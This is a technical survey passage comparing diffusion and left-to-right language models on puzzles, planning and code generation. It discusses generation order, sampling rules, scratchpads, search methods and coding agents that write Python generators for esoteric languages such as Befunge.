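*Dream 7B* (2025) reports that a general-purpose diffusion model with seven billion parameters did much better on Countdown and Sudoku than Qwen2.5 7B and LLaMA3 8B, which write from left to right. On three-number Countdown, the diffusion model also beat a version of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters.

Other diffusion models don't always show this advantage. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) compared LLaDA, an open diffusion model with eight billion parameters, with the left-to-right Llama 3.1 8B on 256 three-number Countdown problems. They scored the same without a written plan, and both gained 12.1 percentage points with one. If filling in tokens in any order were enough to make a model good at Countdown, LLaDA should have scored higher than Llama without the plan.

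Trainin and colleagues tested newer models, including DiffusionGemma, which Google derived from its left-to-right model Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma scored highest of the five models on Countdown and Sudoku. It did much worse than the others at planning trips between cities, but largely because the grading program couldn't read its answers. Comparing DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 removes some differences between models, but not all, because the two were trained differently after they diverged. Trainin and colleagues accept that the comparison can't establish what caused the higher scores.

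Some developers now combine left-to-right training with diffusion training. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) describes a model that first learns to write from left to right and then trains on both objectives. The paper's reason is that diffusion training treats every token order alike, although ordinary language has a strong left-to-right structure.

### The cost of learning every order

Learning to fill in any pattern of blanks can be much harder than learning to predict the next token. Suppose a text lists some random numbers and then many facts calculated from them. Predicting the facts from the numbers is easy, but recovering the numbers from some of the facts can be like breaking a code. Kim and colleagues prove that, for some simple data of this kind, no efficient method can solve a large share of the patterns that diffusion training produces, though the proof relies on an unproved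 prediction from statistical physics. A model that trains on all patterns faces this difficulty whatever its size, even if it never has to solve the hard ones when it writes.

The same problem is milder in English text. Kim and colleagues found that a masked diffusion model had a loss of 3.17 when predicting text from left to right and 3.25 when predicting it in random order. *SDAR* (2025) reports that left-to-right models reach a lower training loss and do better on later tests than masked diffusion models with the same architecture, data and training budget.

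Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality*, found that diffusion models fail to learn linear regression reliably. In each problem, the model sees 20 inputs with their weighted sums, then has to work out the sums for 20 new inputs that use the same hidden list of up to 20 weights. The left-to-right model learned this with almost no error. With 20 weights, standard masked diffusion was unstable in training and never recovered the hidden list.

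On the path-star task, the left-to-right model stayed at the guessing rate, while masked diffusion could reach almost 100%. But some of the eight diffusion runs succeeded and others stalled, depending on the random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Wang and colleagues think a run has to learn the backward order early, or it settles into guessing forwards. On Sudoku, diffusion was nearly perfect and the left-to-right model solved no puzzles. Left-to-right models solved 7% to 21% of Sudoku puzzles in the other studies, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the puzzles and the training.

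They also built a hybrid called Jigsaw, which picks the block of tokens it predicts with the most confidence and then writes that block from left to right. Jigsaw learned linear regression and solved nearly all the Sudokus, but it did no better than guessing on the path-star task. It could choose the order of the blocks, but within a block it still had to write the earlier nodes of the route first. Reducing the blocks to a single token fixed the problem. A model needs to be able to choose the order at the scale over which tokens depend on each other, which for a Befunge program could be anything from two neighbouring characters to the whole grid.

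Diffusion models often write nearly left to right even when they could use another order. *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?* (2026) measures this by the share of steps at which a model fills the leftmost remaining blank, so a score of 1 means strict left-to-right writing. *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that both LLaDA and SDAR stay close to left-to-right order when they write Python, although a confidence rule lets them choose any blank within a block. This is reasonable if the next token is usually the easiest to predict. But when a model writes this way, its score on ordinary text may be very weak evidence about the value of other orders.

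### Can free order skip the decisions that matter?

Ni and colleagues argue that filling in the easy tokens first can be harmful. In a solution to a maths problem, words such as "Therefore" and "Since" often mark points where the argument could continue in several ways. A left-to-right model has to choose one when it reaches such a word, but a diffusion model tends to leave the word blank, write what follows, and then pick a connective that fits, after the surrounding text has determined how the argument continues.

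To test this, they ran the same diffusion models in free order and in left-to-right order, and counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct. With one attempt, free order did about as well as left-to-right order and often better, but left-to-right order did better as the number of attempts grew. Given 1,024 attempts per problem on a set of Python problems, LLaDA solved 21.3% of the set only in left-to-right order and 0.6% only in free order. Larger blocks, which give the model more freedom to choose the order, steadily lowered the scores for repeated attempts.

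These results concern the variety of a model's answers more than its ability to plan. Variety matters because reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one. Ni and colleagues therefore made LLaDA write from left to right during reinforcement learning. The trained model reached 89.1% on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, and could still fill in several tokens at once.

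Jeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility*, blame the sampling rule, not the freedom to fill in tokens in any order. Under the rule that Ni and colleagues used, the program draws a token for every blank, keeps the one with the highest probability and discards the rest. Under the alternative, it first chooses the blank where the network is most confident, then draws a token for it. The two rules give the same result if the program always takes the most likely token, but they differ greatly when it samples.

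For example, suppose the network gives one completion of the four-cell Sudoku a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. If the program chooses a cell first and then draws its digit, the rarer completion appears 20% of the time. If it draws all four digits first, it will choose any digit from the common completion over those from the rarer one. The rarer completion then appears only if all four draws come from it, which has a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. With more blanks, it almost never appears.

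LLaDA behaved similarly. At a fairly high temperature, the first rule chose a token other than the most likely one only 0.7% of the time on GSM8K, compared with 37.6% for the second. When Jeon and colleagues switched to the second rule, free order solved about as many problems over repeated attempts as left-to-right order did, but no more. The second rule also puts off uncertain tokens, so putting them off can't have been the main cause of the loss.

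Any-order generation overtook left-to-right generation when the model filled in its most uncertain position first and then went back to choosing positions by confidence. With this method, 64 attempts solved 69.7% of the Python problems that a single attempt missed, compared with 54.5% in left-to-right order. On GSM8K, the figures were 94.0% and 93.0%. The method also sampled the first token at a higher temperature, but the same change helped left-to-right generation much less.

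The model does best at Sudoku when it fills in the cells it is surest of first, rather than starting with the most uncertain ones. A Befunge program has many workable layouts, and deciding on the return path early could make the remaining characters easier to place. A grid program may therefore need a different order from a grid puzzle, and we can't determine the best order for grid programs from experiments on Sudoku.

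## Does freedom of order help with ordinary code?

Programmers move back and forth as they write code, and many papers on diffusion models for code conclude from this that a free writing order should suit programming. For example, *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who writes some functions first and the code that calls them later, and contrasts this with left-to-right generation.

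The example is weaker evidence than it seems. Python programmers usually put helper functions above the code that calls them, so a model writing from top to bottom would often write the helpers first, as this developer did. People also go back to earlier code because they forgot something, ran the program or changed their minds, which doesn't show that a model given the whole request needs to do the same.

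### Filling a gap from left to right

Left-to-right models can already write out of order in one limited way. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, cut training documents into a beginning, a middle and an end, and moved the middle to the end. Take this function:

```
def total(prices, tax):
    subtotal = sum(prices)
    return subtotal * (1 + tax)
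```

If the second line is the middle, the training text contains the first line, then the third, then the second, with markers to show which piece is which. The model still predicts one token after another. But when it predicts the second line, it has already read the third, so it can tell that it needs a variable named `subtotal` and that the tax comes later. In terms of the chain rule, the model has learned

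p(beginning) × p(end | beginning) × p(middle | beginning, end).

A code editor can then supply the text before and after the cursor, and the model writes what goes between them. Bavarian and colleagues found that training on a large share of rearranged documents did not make models worse at ordinary left-to-right writing, across a wide range of model sizes, and recommended it as the default. *Meet in the Middle* (2023) instead used one model to write forwards from the beginning of the gap and another to write backwards from its end until they met.

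Both methods need someone to mark the gap. If a model has written `def total(prices):` and the function turns out to need a tax rate, the model can add a second parameter only if the editor opens a gap in the signature. Masked diffusion models, by contrast, can choose where to write next.

### Diffusion models against left-to-right models

Li and colleagues compared seven diffusion models with four left-to-right ones of 6.7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of problems that eight of these 11 models solved at the first attempt. HumanEval has 164 short Python functions, MBPP+ has simple Python problems with strict tests, and the part of LiveCodeBench used here has contest problems from October 2024 to April 2025.

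| Model | Type | HumanEval | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury Coder Small | diffusion, size unpublished | 85.4% | 79.1% | 19.9% |
| Dream-Coder 7B | diffusion | 76.2% | 70.1% | 19.6% |
| DiffuCoder 7B | diffusion | 69.5% | 66.6% | 9.1% |
| LLaDA 8B | diffusion | 47.0% | 49.2% | 6.1% |
| Seed-Coder 8B | left-to-right | 86.5% | 73.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | left-to-right | 85.1% | 73.3% | 24.9% |
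| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | left-to-right | 77.4% | 68.8% | 12.6% |
| CodeLlama 7B | left-to-right | 41.5% | 49.6% | 9.2% |

Seed-Coder and Qwen3 beat every open diffusion model on all three tests. Mercury, a commercial model from Inception Labs, did best on MBPP+ but not on the harder contest problems. Li and colleagues chose each model's settings from results on the same benchmarks. If anything, this favours the diffusion models, because they have more settings to choose.

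Three of the diffusion models together solved 105 problems that three strong left-to-right models all missed, and the left-to-right models solved 149 that the diffusion models missed. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the two kinds complement each other. But any two groups of different models would differ in which problems they solve, and Li and colleagues don't report the same comparison for two groups of left-to-right models.

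The diffusion models seemed to handle long inputs better, but this probably has more to do with the choice of Llama 2 for comparison than with diffusion. When the task was to find a function from its description, Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 61.2% with 1,000 tokens of code to 1.2% with 8,000, while DiffuCoder's fell only from 37.2% to 28.5%. However, Meta built Llama 2 for inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, and its accuracy collapsed at about that length.

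These models also differ in their training data, so comparisons between more closely matched models are more informative. *DiffuCoder* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took the left-to-right Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and trained it further as a diffusion model on 130 billion tokens of code. The diffusion model then averaged 52.6% across several benchmarks, compared with 52.2% for the original. After both had trained on the same instruction data, the left-to-right model reached 61.3% and the diffusion model 53.7%. Reinforcement learning raised the diffusion model to 56.5%.

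*Stable-DiffCoder* (2026) reports the opposite result. Its diffusion model reuses Seed-Coder's training pipeline and data, and it beats the Seed-Coder model of the same size on almost every benchmark. This is the best evidence that diffusion can produce a better coder, but freedom of order may not be the reason. According to *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025), the model works in blocks, and *Stable-DiffCoder* attributes the improvement to its curriculum and training design. As with Countdown, diffusion training may help even where a free order adds little.

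### Changing only the order

Li and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates order from training. They took two versions of LLaDA and varied the length of the blocks that the model completes from left to right. With blocks of one token, the model writes strictly from left to right. With one block of 512 tokens, it can fill the whole answer in any order. The weights are the same throughout. Here are the results for the original LLaDA 8B:

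| Benchmark | 1 token | 16 tokens | 128 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 40.9% | 46.3% | 38.4% | 17.1% |
| MBPP | 38.8% | 39.2% | 39.8% | 28.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 7.9% | 6.2% | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| HumanEval in C++ | 26.8% | 27.4% | 25.0% | 5.5% |
| HumanEval in Java | 38.4% | 39.6% | 40.9% | 21.3% |

Complete freedom of order did worse than strict left-to-right order in all 14 comparisons, across two models and seven benchmarks. A little freedom sometimes helped. For example, allowing any order within blocks of 16 tokens raised the HumanEval score by about nine problems. A block that size holds roughly a line or two of Python, so the gain can't come from writing the end of a program before its beginning.

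The poor scores with complete freedom don't prove that every free order is bad for code. The model chooses its order by confidence, which may work badly when the whole answer is blank. For instance, the model might fill in the end of the answer too early and leave too little room for the program. Order clearly affects how well these models do. Dream-Coder solved 69.5% of HumanEval when it first filled in the blanks it was most confident about, and 34.1% when it filled them in in random order.

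### How far do the models depart from left-to-right order?

Gong and colleagues directly measured the order in which models fill in blanks. Their global measure is the share of steps at which a model fills the leftmost remaining blank or one of the first few. Their local measure is how often it fills the blank right after the token it has just written. For LLaDA, Dream and DiffuCoder, both measures were closer to 1 than to 0, and they were higher for models adapted from left-to-right ones.

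Part of the reason is that the model is most confident about the blanks next to the prompt, where it has the most context. Filling one blank makes the next one easier to predict, so the model tends to fill them from left to right.

The models wrote code in a less left-to-right order than mathematics on the global measure, and the order varied more. They more often left an early blank unfilled until much later, which Gong and colleagues compare to a programmer jumping back and forth. This is the kind of difference we would expect from the argument about writing order, but it doesn't show that writing in this order makes the code better.

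In a diffusion model, temperature affects both which tokens the model chooses and the order in which it generates them. When Gong and colleagues raised DiffuCoder's temperature from 0.2 to 1.2, the model generated tokens in a less left-to-right order and solved more problems within ten attempts. They interpreted this as a latent ability that reinforcement learning could bring out. But varied tokens alone can improve the best of ten attempts, as they do for left-to-right models, so we can't tell how much the varied order contributed.

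Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From Interface to Inference*, looked at the finished programs instead. They ran the same diffusion models in strict left-to-right order and in order of confidence, then parsed each program into a syntax tree, which shows how its functions, loops and statements nest. For each program written in order of confidence, they found the most similar of 32 left-to-right attempts at the same problem. The matches were close, and much closer than for programs written in random order. This was true even among programs that passed the tests, which means that other correct structures existed but the models seldom found them.

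The two papers are compatible, since a model can fill in its tokens in an unusual order and still produce the same program. Kim and colleagues also ran their comparison at a temperature of 0.2, where DiffuCoder stays closest to left-to-right order. Programs written at 1.2 might differ more.

### Knowing what to write but not where

Kim and colleagues think the cause is that a masked diffusion model has to give every token a fixed place. Early in generation, the model may predict with near certainty that a function needs a `return False` somewhere, but not whether it belongs inside the loop or after it. Suppose it gives `return` a probability of 0.3 at each of three positions, and a colon a probability of 0.8 at one. If the model fills the position with the highest probability first, it writes the colon before the `return`, even though the `return` matters more.

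They measure this with two quantities. If pᵢ(v) is the probability of token v at blank i, then

m(v) = Σᵢ pᵢ(v) and LOC(v) = maxᵢ pᵢ(v) / m(v).

The first adds up the token's probability over all the blanks, and the second is the largest share of that total at any one blank. The `return` has a total of 0.9 and a largest share of one third, while the colon has a total of 0.8 and a largest share of 1. Real models left many tokens with a high total and a low share unwritten, and the tokens they did write tended to have a higher share.

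This fits the explanation, but the measure doesn't distinguish uncertain tokens from common ones. If a program needs ten commas and the network predicts every position with certainty, the comma has a total of 10 and a largest share of only 0.1.

A model that can insert text doesn't need to know in advance where each token will end up. Kim and colleagues turned Dream-Coder 7B into such a model by training it on 2.6 million Python examples with some tokens blanked out and others deleted, so that it learned both to fill in blanks and to choose where to insert new ones. The resulting model switched between unfinished parts of the syntax tree much more than Dream-Coder did, and had more of them unfinished at once.

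The effect on correctness was small. With four attempts at each HumanEval problem, Dream-Coder solved 81.3% and the insertion model 78.7%, but the insertion model was ahead with 16 attempts. On MBPP the two were about equal overall, though the insertion model was slightly ahead with one attempt after an adjustment to how it places insertions. The insertion model had also received extra training, which could account for gains of this size. In Li and colleagues' tests, DreamOn, another Dream model that can lengthen or shorten its row of blanks, scored 52.4% on HumanEval, against 56.7% for the original Dream.

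Insertion would also work less well for Befunge than for Python, because shifting the rest of a row can break the program, as it did in the countdown.

Kim and colleagues' second model chooses an order for whole segments, such as lines, and writes the tokens inside each one from left to right. They trained this 125-million-parameter model to solve school maths problems by writing short Python programs. It did more than 6% better when it chose the order of the segments than when it wrote them from left to right or in random order. It also beat a left-to-right model of the same size by at least 5.5% when both had the same amount of time.

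This is the clearest case of order alone improving code. The first comparison uses the same weights, so differences in data or training can't explain the gap. But the result comes from a very small model on one kind of problem, and nobody has yet shown the same effect in a large model.

### Speed

Commercial interest in diffusion coders is mostly about speed. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* credits Mercury Coder with up to ten times the speed of left-to-right models built to be fast, at comparable quality. Gong and colleagues list published HumanEval scores of 90.0% for Mercury, 89.6% for Google's Gemini Diffusion and 90.2% for GPT-4o. On the harder BigCodeBench, GPT-4o led by about four points. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026) still names Mercury, Gemini Diffusion and ByteDance's Seed Diffusion as examples of large diffusion systems. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so matching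 it is weak evidence of how diffusion compares with the best left-to-right models now.

The speed comes from filling several blanks in each round, and a model could do that while keeping roughly to left-to-right order. In open models it also costs accuracy. Li and colleagues gave DiffuCoder 512 blanks per HumanEval problem and varied the number of rounds:

| Rounds | Seconds per problem | Problems solved |
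|---|---|---|
| 512 | 39.5 | 61.6% |
| 256 | 19.9 | 62.2% |
| 128 | 10.0 | 51.8% |
| 64 | 5.0 | 41.5% |
| 32 | 2.5 | 38.4% |

Filling two tokens at a time did not lower the score, but filling four lowered it by about ten points. The number of blanks also matters, and the user usually has to set it before the model starts. Dream-Coder solved 64.0% of HumanEval with 128 blanks and 52.4% with 2,048. A left-to-right model doesn't need a preset length because it stops when the program is finished.

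### Lines and trees

Researchers have also tried to give models more information about a program's structure without changing the order in which the models write. *Beyond Sequences* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes code as two-dimensional, with lines in one direction and the tokens within each line in the other. In the first two layers of its model, CoDE, each token can use information only from its own line. The network also calculates a vector for each line from the line break just before it, and later layers add that vector to every token in the line. This vector replaces the usual position numbers and is meant to capture how the line relates to earlier ones.

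CoDE has 71 million parameters and writes from left to right. It solved 2.69% of HumanEval on the first attempt, compared with 2.50% for the best of six other ways of encoding position. With ten attempts, it solved seven of the 164 problems, and the best of the others solved five. Both differences are too small to mean much.

Its advantage is clearer on text longer than the 512 tokens it trained on. When Zhang and colleagues removed only the restriction to single lines, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) rose from 4.46 to 4.52 at 512 tokens, but from 4.08 to 5.21 at 4,096. A similarity score for predicted next lines fell from 27.9 to 24.7, and the number of HumanEval problems solved fell from seven to six.

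The line structure therefore seems to help the model read long files. CoDE's largest gain was in looking up what a named function returns, where it scored 99% and the best alternative scored 25%. It kept nearly all of that gain without the restriction, so the vectors are the more likely cause, but Zhang and colleagues never removed only the vectors. CoDE doesn't represent columns, so it wouldn't help a model put a `^` under a `>`. Zhang and colleagues considered a grid but rejected it because lines vary so much in length that most of the grid would be padding.

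Other methods use a program's syntax tree. *GramTrans* (2025) describes some methods that write a program as a sequence of grammar rules and others that write out its syntax tree. A model using grammar rules still produces one symbol at a time, but it can decide that a function contains a loop followed by a return before it writes any of the loop. Li and colleagues describe TreeDiff, which uses syntax trees in diffusion by blanking out whole branches during training. This improved the syntax of its programs.

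### Does the advantage appear where it should?

If writing order limits models on ordinary code, a freer order should help most in programs whose early lines depend heavily on later ones. None of these studies sorts its problems by this kind of dependence, and Li and colleagues don't say whether the 105 problems that only diffusion models solved share it. In one problem that they print, the difference was efficiency. Mercury's program searched a graph once, while Seed-Coder's searched it repeatedly in nested loops and ran out of time.

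The indirect evidence gives little support to the prediction. Contest problems should need more planning than simple exercises, but both versions of LLaDA did best on LiveCodeBench's contest problems in strict left-to-right order. Their scores were below 10%, so the differences come from few problems. The clearest gain from choosing an order came on school maths, where the programs are mostly short chains of arithmetic.

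The benchmarks may be a poor test of whether freedom of order helps. A function's signature is one of the few early decisions in Python that depend on the code below it, and HumanEval already gives the model each function's name and inputs.

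## Do scratchpads, drafts and revision remove the constraint?

Left-to-right models can gain much of the freedom of a diffusion model without changing how they produce tokens. They can settle the hard decisions in a scratchpad, write a draft and replace it, or write a program that assembles the answer. If these methods work well enough, writing order limits only models that have to answer immediately.

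### Deciding in one order and writing in another

A scratchpad lets a model work out the layout of the Befunge countdown before it writes any of the grid. It might start with the loop body, `:.1-:`, then put the test below the end of the body, run the return path back to column 2, and note that row one needs a `>` in that column. The `>` is still the second character the model writes in its answer, but the scratchpad already contains the reason for it.

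The model still can't change the `>` once it is in the answer, but this does little harm if it has already settled the layout in a scratchpad. The argument also assumes that the model hasn't made the later decisions when it writes the early tokens, and a scratchpad removes that assumption.

A full draft also lets the model check its work by following the pointer through the grid. If it uses ten tokens per step to record the position, instruction and stack, it needs about 460 tokens to check the 46 steps of the 18-character countdown program.

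The model then has to copy the final draft into its answer. Wen and colleagues found that frontier models often miscopy repetitive strings, so a model could plan the program correctly and still misalign it when copying it.

### Searching with an outer program

Early scratchpads didn't help much when a wrong first step could make the problem unsolvable. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers, using each once, to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9), but a player who starts with 4 + 9 = 13 is left with 10, 13 and 13, which can't make 24. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (2023) notes that GPT-4 solved 4% of these puzzles even with chain-of-thought prompting.

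*Tree of Thoughts* (2023) added an outer program that kept track of several partial answers. GPT-4 proposed next steps, then judged whether the numbers left after each one were "sure", "likely" or "impossible" to reach 24. The program continued only from the promising ones. GPT-4 solved 74% of the puzzles this way. But the search took about 280 model runs per puzzle, because it visited about 70 partial answers and ran the model four times for each, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023).

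The same method worked on 5×5 crosswords, which are closer to grid programs because every letter belongs to both an across word and a down word. GPT-4 could fill in the clues in any order. After each word, it judged whether every remaining clue could still be filled, and the program went back if one couldn't. It got 60% of the words right, compared with less than 16% for ordinary prompting or a chain of thought. Without returning to earlier boards, it got only 20% right, although it could still choose which clue to fill next, so going back mattered more than choosing the order on this task.

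The search also depended on GPT-4's judgement of unfinished boards. The program sometimes abandoned a correctly solved board because GPT-4 rejected some of its words as impossible. The puzzles contain rare or obsolete words that GPT-4 may not have recognised.

*Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) had the model write out the search in its own text. Its crossword prompt contained five worked searches, of which three completed the puzzle and two filled eight or nine of the ten words. The method beat earlier prompting methods that didn't use an external search program. But an early mistake usually led to others, so the paper classifies failures by the model's first mistake. A scratchpad gives a model room to correct its mistakes, but the model still has to detect them.

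### How far does long reasoning go?

Reasoning models do much of this searching in their own scratchpads. The clearest sign that this helps is that GPT-5.5's maze score rose sharply when Rodríguez Salgado let it reason first, even though it still wrote from left to right.

Reasoning models can also write very long plans. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) cites valid plans of up to 1,194 steps. By LeCun's formula, a model with a 1% error rate per step would produce a valid plan of that length about six times in a million. So the models must make far fewer errors or correct most of them before they answer.

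But a long plan doesn't necessarily need much lookahead, since in Blocksworld a model can start by putting every block on the table. *Analysis of Optimality* looks at the shortest plans instead, and relates them to the path-star task. To reach a block with three others on top of it, the model must unstack each of the three and put it down, which takes six actions. Before taking any of them, the model should find out which stack holds the block it needs.

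*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) also treats solution length as a poor measure of difficulty. The shortest solutions to its 50 tasks range from 2 to 63 actions. Some of the longest come from Gripper, where a robot with two grippers carries objects by repeating one simple pattern. Blocksworld plans can be much shorter but harder to find, because achieving one part of the goal can interfere with another.

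Suppose block C is on top of A, B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A model that starts by putting B on C has built part of the tower, but A is now under both blocks, so the model has to take them off. The shortest plan moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. Choosing the first move correctly requires thinking about all three. A scratchpad gives a model room to try the wrong start and discard it before answering.

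Long reasoning also costs money, and the cost rises with the difficulty of the problem. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) tested an agent with tools on 50 Blocksworld problems in five categories. Each problem cost between 8 and 63 cents, depending on the category. The agent did worse on complex problems, particularly when blocks differed in size or it couldn't see all of them. It took invalid steps, broke rules and sometimes stopped too early. These failures are weak evidence about writing order, because an agent that had lost track of the blocks would make invalid moves whatever order it wrote in.

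A model can avoid most of the search by giving it to a conventional program. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* has models describe a problem in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, so that a planning program can solve it. On four PlanBench task sets, this raised GPT-5 mini's average from 76.6% to 91.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 74.7% to 89.7%. GPT-5.4 reached 100% on three of the sets and more than 90% on the fourth, far more than it scored on its own. Gemini 3 Flash, which was already nearly perfect on its own, gained nothing.

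Describing a problem takes much less lookahead than solving it. The model can list the blocks and the goal in almost any order, because the planner reads the whole description before it chooses an action. Similarly, a model can describe where each character of a grid program goes and let a conventional program write out the rows.

### Placing characters by coordinates

This is a form of metaprogramming in which a program written in a familiar language outputs the program the user wants. The following Python program produces the Befunge countdown by storing each character under its column and row, then printing the finished grid.

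```
grid = {}

def put(x, y, text):
    for i, char in enumerate(text):
        grid[x + i, y] = char

body = ":.1-:"
put(3, 1, body)
turn = 3 + len(body)
put(turn, 1, "v")
put(turn, 2, "_@")
put(2, 2, "^")
put(2, 1, ">")
put(1, 1, "5")

for y in (1, 2):
    width = max(x for x, row in grid if row == y)
    print("".join(grid.get((x, y), " ") for x in range(1, width + 1)))
```

A model still writes this text from left to right, but it makes its decisions about the countdown in roughly the order a person might think of them. It starts with the loop body, sends the pointer down, and adds the test and the return path. Its last calls to `put` add the `>` and the `5`, which come first in the grid.

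The program also does the counting. The body has five characters, so `turn` is 8, and both the `v` and the underscore go in column 8. If the model wants each number on its own line, it can change the body to `:.a,1-:`. Python then sets `turn` to 10, and the output is:

```
5>:.a,1-:v
 ^       _@
```

Here the alignment takes care of itself, whereas the same edit made directly to the grid caused an endless loop.

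The model can even change a cell it has already set without editing the earlier code. If it adds `put(1, 1, "9")` after the last call, the new digit replaces the `5`, and the program counts down from nine. The Python tokens stay fixed once written, but later calls can change any cell of the grid until the printing loop runs.

The model still has to plan ahead to some extent. Its first call puts the loop body in column 3, so it has to assume that two cells to the left are enough for everything that comes before the loop body. In a larger program, it would also have to keep paths from crossing, although `put` could raise an error before overwriting a cell. The Python is about 20 times as long as the Befunge it produces, but a model could reuse `put` and the printing loop in its next program.

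The method also needs a Python interpreter. Without one, the model would have to work out the grid in its scratchpad and do the counting itself. A coding agent can run the program and look at the result.

### Six coding agents

The best evidence on how well this works comes from a study of coding agents by Sharma and colleagues. They used the EsoLang-Bench problems in every language except Unlambda, which they left out because its interpreter was slow. They tested three Claude models in Claude Code, two versions of GPT-5.4 in Codex, and Kimi K2.5 in OpenCode. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode let a model edit files and run commands.

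Each agent worked through a language's 80 problems in a fixed order and could not return to a finished one. It could run its programs on its own test inputs any number of times, and it kept its files from one problem to the next. It had three chances to submit a solution for hidden tests. The prompt contained a short guide to the language but no advice to write generators.

| Agent | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Shakespeare | Whitespace |
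|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 80 | 79 | 80 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 64 | 70 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 12 | 56 | 80 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11 | 5 | 17 | 71 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 65 |

Befunge scores therefore ranged from 5% to 100%, but the same six agents are within 6.6 percentage points of each other on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real faults in Python projects. Two more runs of each agent in each language changed no score by more than two problems, and Opus and GPT-5.4 xhigh did almost as well in Befunge when they ran in OpenCode.

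Befunge's grid doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Every agent solved at least as many problems in Befunge as in Brainfuck, and Sonnet solved over five times as many.

The guide to Befunge includes a one-row program that prints "Hello World!", which appears to be a complete solution to the first problem, so Haiku may have been able to copy one of its four correct solutions. The paper also lists the model behind Kimi K2.5 as "kimi-k2-thinking", the name of an earlier model, so it isn't certain which of the two produced the results listed for Kimi K2.5.

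Opus and GPT-5.4 xhigh often avoided writing Befunge or Brainfuck themselves. In the main Brainfuck run, Opus wrote the first three programs by hand. Its 1,884-character program for the fourth problem, adding two integers, failed the hidden tests. Opus then wrote a Python library that tracked the memory pointer and gave the memory cells fixed roles. The library produced a 24,500-character program that passed, and Opus reused the library for later problems. When a generated program failed, the agents that succeeded with this method corrected the Python and regenerated the program instead of patching the Brainfuck.

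All the generators that Sharma and colleagues show are for Brainfuck, so we know less about how the agents laid out their Befunge programs. The agents may have placed characters by coordinates, as in the countdown example, or used Python to join rows of text. Some solutions may have needed only one row.

### What happens without generators?

Sharma and colleagues then made the two strongest agents write each program directly. The table shows how many Brainfuck problems the agents solved with generators in three languages and without a generator.

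| Agent | Python | JavaScript | Rust | No generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 63 | 55 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 79 | 77 | 79 | 29 |

The paper shows the Befunge results only in a bar chart without printed numbers, but it describes the drops in both languages as tens of percentage points. Sharma and colleagues add on their project page that the ban barely affected Whitespace and Shakespeare.

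The difficulty of writing a grid from left to right can't alone explain the fall in Befunge scores, because scores also fell by 37 and 50 problems in Brainfuck, which has no grid. Sharma and colleagues think that writing Brainfuck directly is hard because the agent has to remember what each memory cell holds and where the pointer is, and a small edit can upset both. A Python generator can store this information in named variables, and it could help with the stack and the layout in Befunge for the same reason.

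The ban also doesn't isolate the effect of commitment, because the agents could still edit their files. An agent that had written row one of a Befunge program could go back and change it, even without the generator.

Sharma and colleagues enforced the ban by removing the agents' access to the shell, the tool for running commands on a computer. This also took away uses of the shell besides running generators, such as counting the columns in a file or comparing a program's output with that of a simple Python solution. The normal prompt includes shell commands for testing and submitting programs. Sharma and colleagues say that the rest of the protocol stayed the same, but don't explain how the agents issued these commands without a shell.

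The agents probably could still test their programs, since losing that ability should have lowered their Shakespeare scores too. Whitespace would be a second check, but the published accounts conflict. The project page says the agents already solved Whitespace problems without building a generator. The paper says Whitespace programs need one, because ordinary editing tools tend to corrupt them, and describes the generator Opus built before its first Whitespace problem. If the paper is right, it is odd that banning generators made so little difference.

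The direct scores are still far above the best Brainfuck score in EsoLang-Bench, which was five problems. The models and conditions differ, so we can't attribute the whole gain to one change. But agents seem to benefit from files and repeated attempts even when they can't use a generator.

The results with JavaScript and Rust suggest another reason why generators help. All three host languages are common, so a generator lets a model do most of the writing in a language it handles well instead of one that is rare in its training data. That would help regardless of the order in which the model wrote. In Befunge, a generator might help by letting the model use a common language, by tracking the layout or by freeing the model from row order, and the ban removes all three possible benefits at once.

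### Advice, helper code and test runs

The weaker agents might have failed because they never thought of writing a generator. To test this, Sharma and colleagues gave three of them written advice based on what Opus had done. The advice for Brainfuck was to treat Python as a compiler, build reusable parts, test many inputs, and correct the generator instead of its output. In another condition, the agents also received working helper code, but no solutions to the problems.

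| Agent | Brainfuck, no help | Brainfuck, advice | Brainfuck, advice and code | Befunge, no help | Befunge, advice | Befunge, advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
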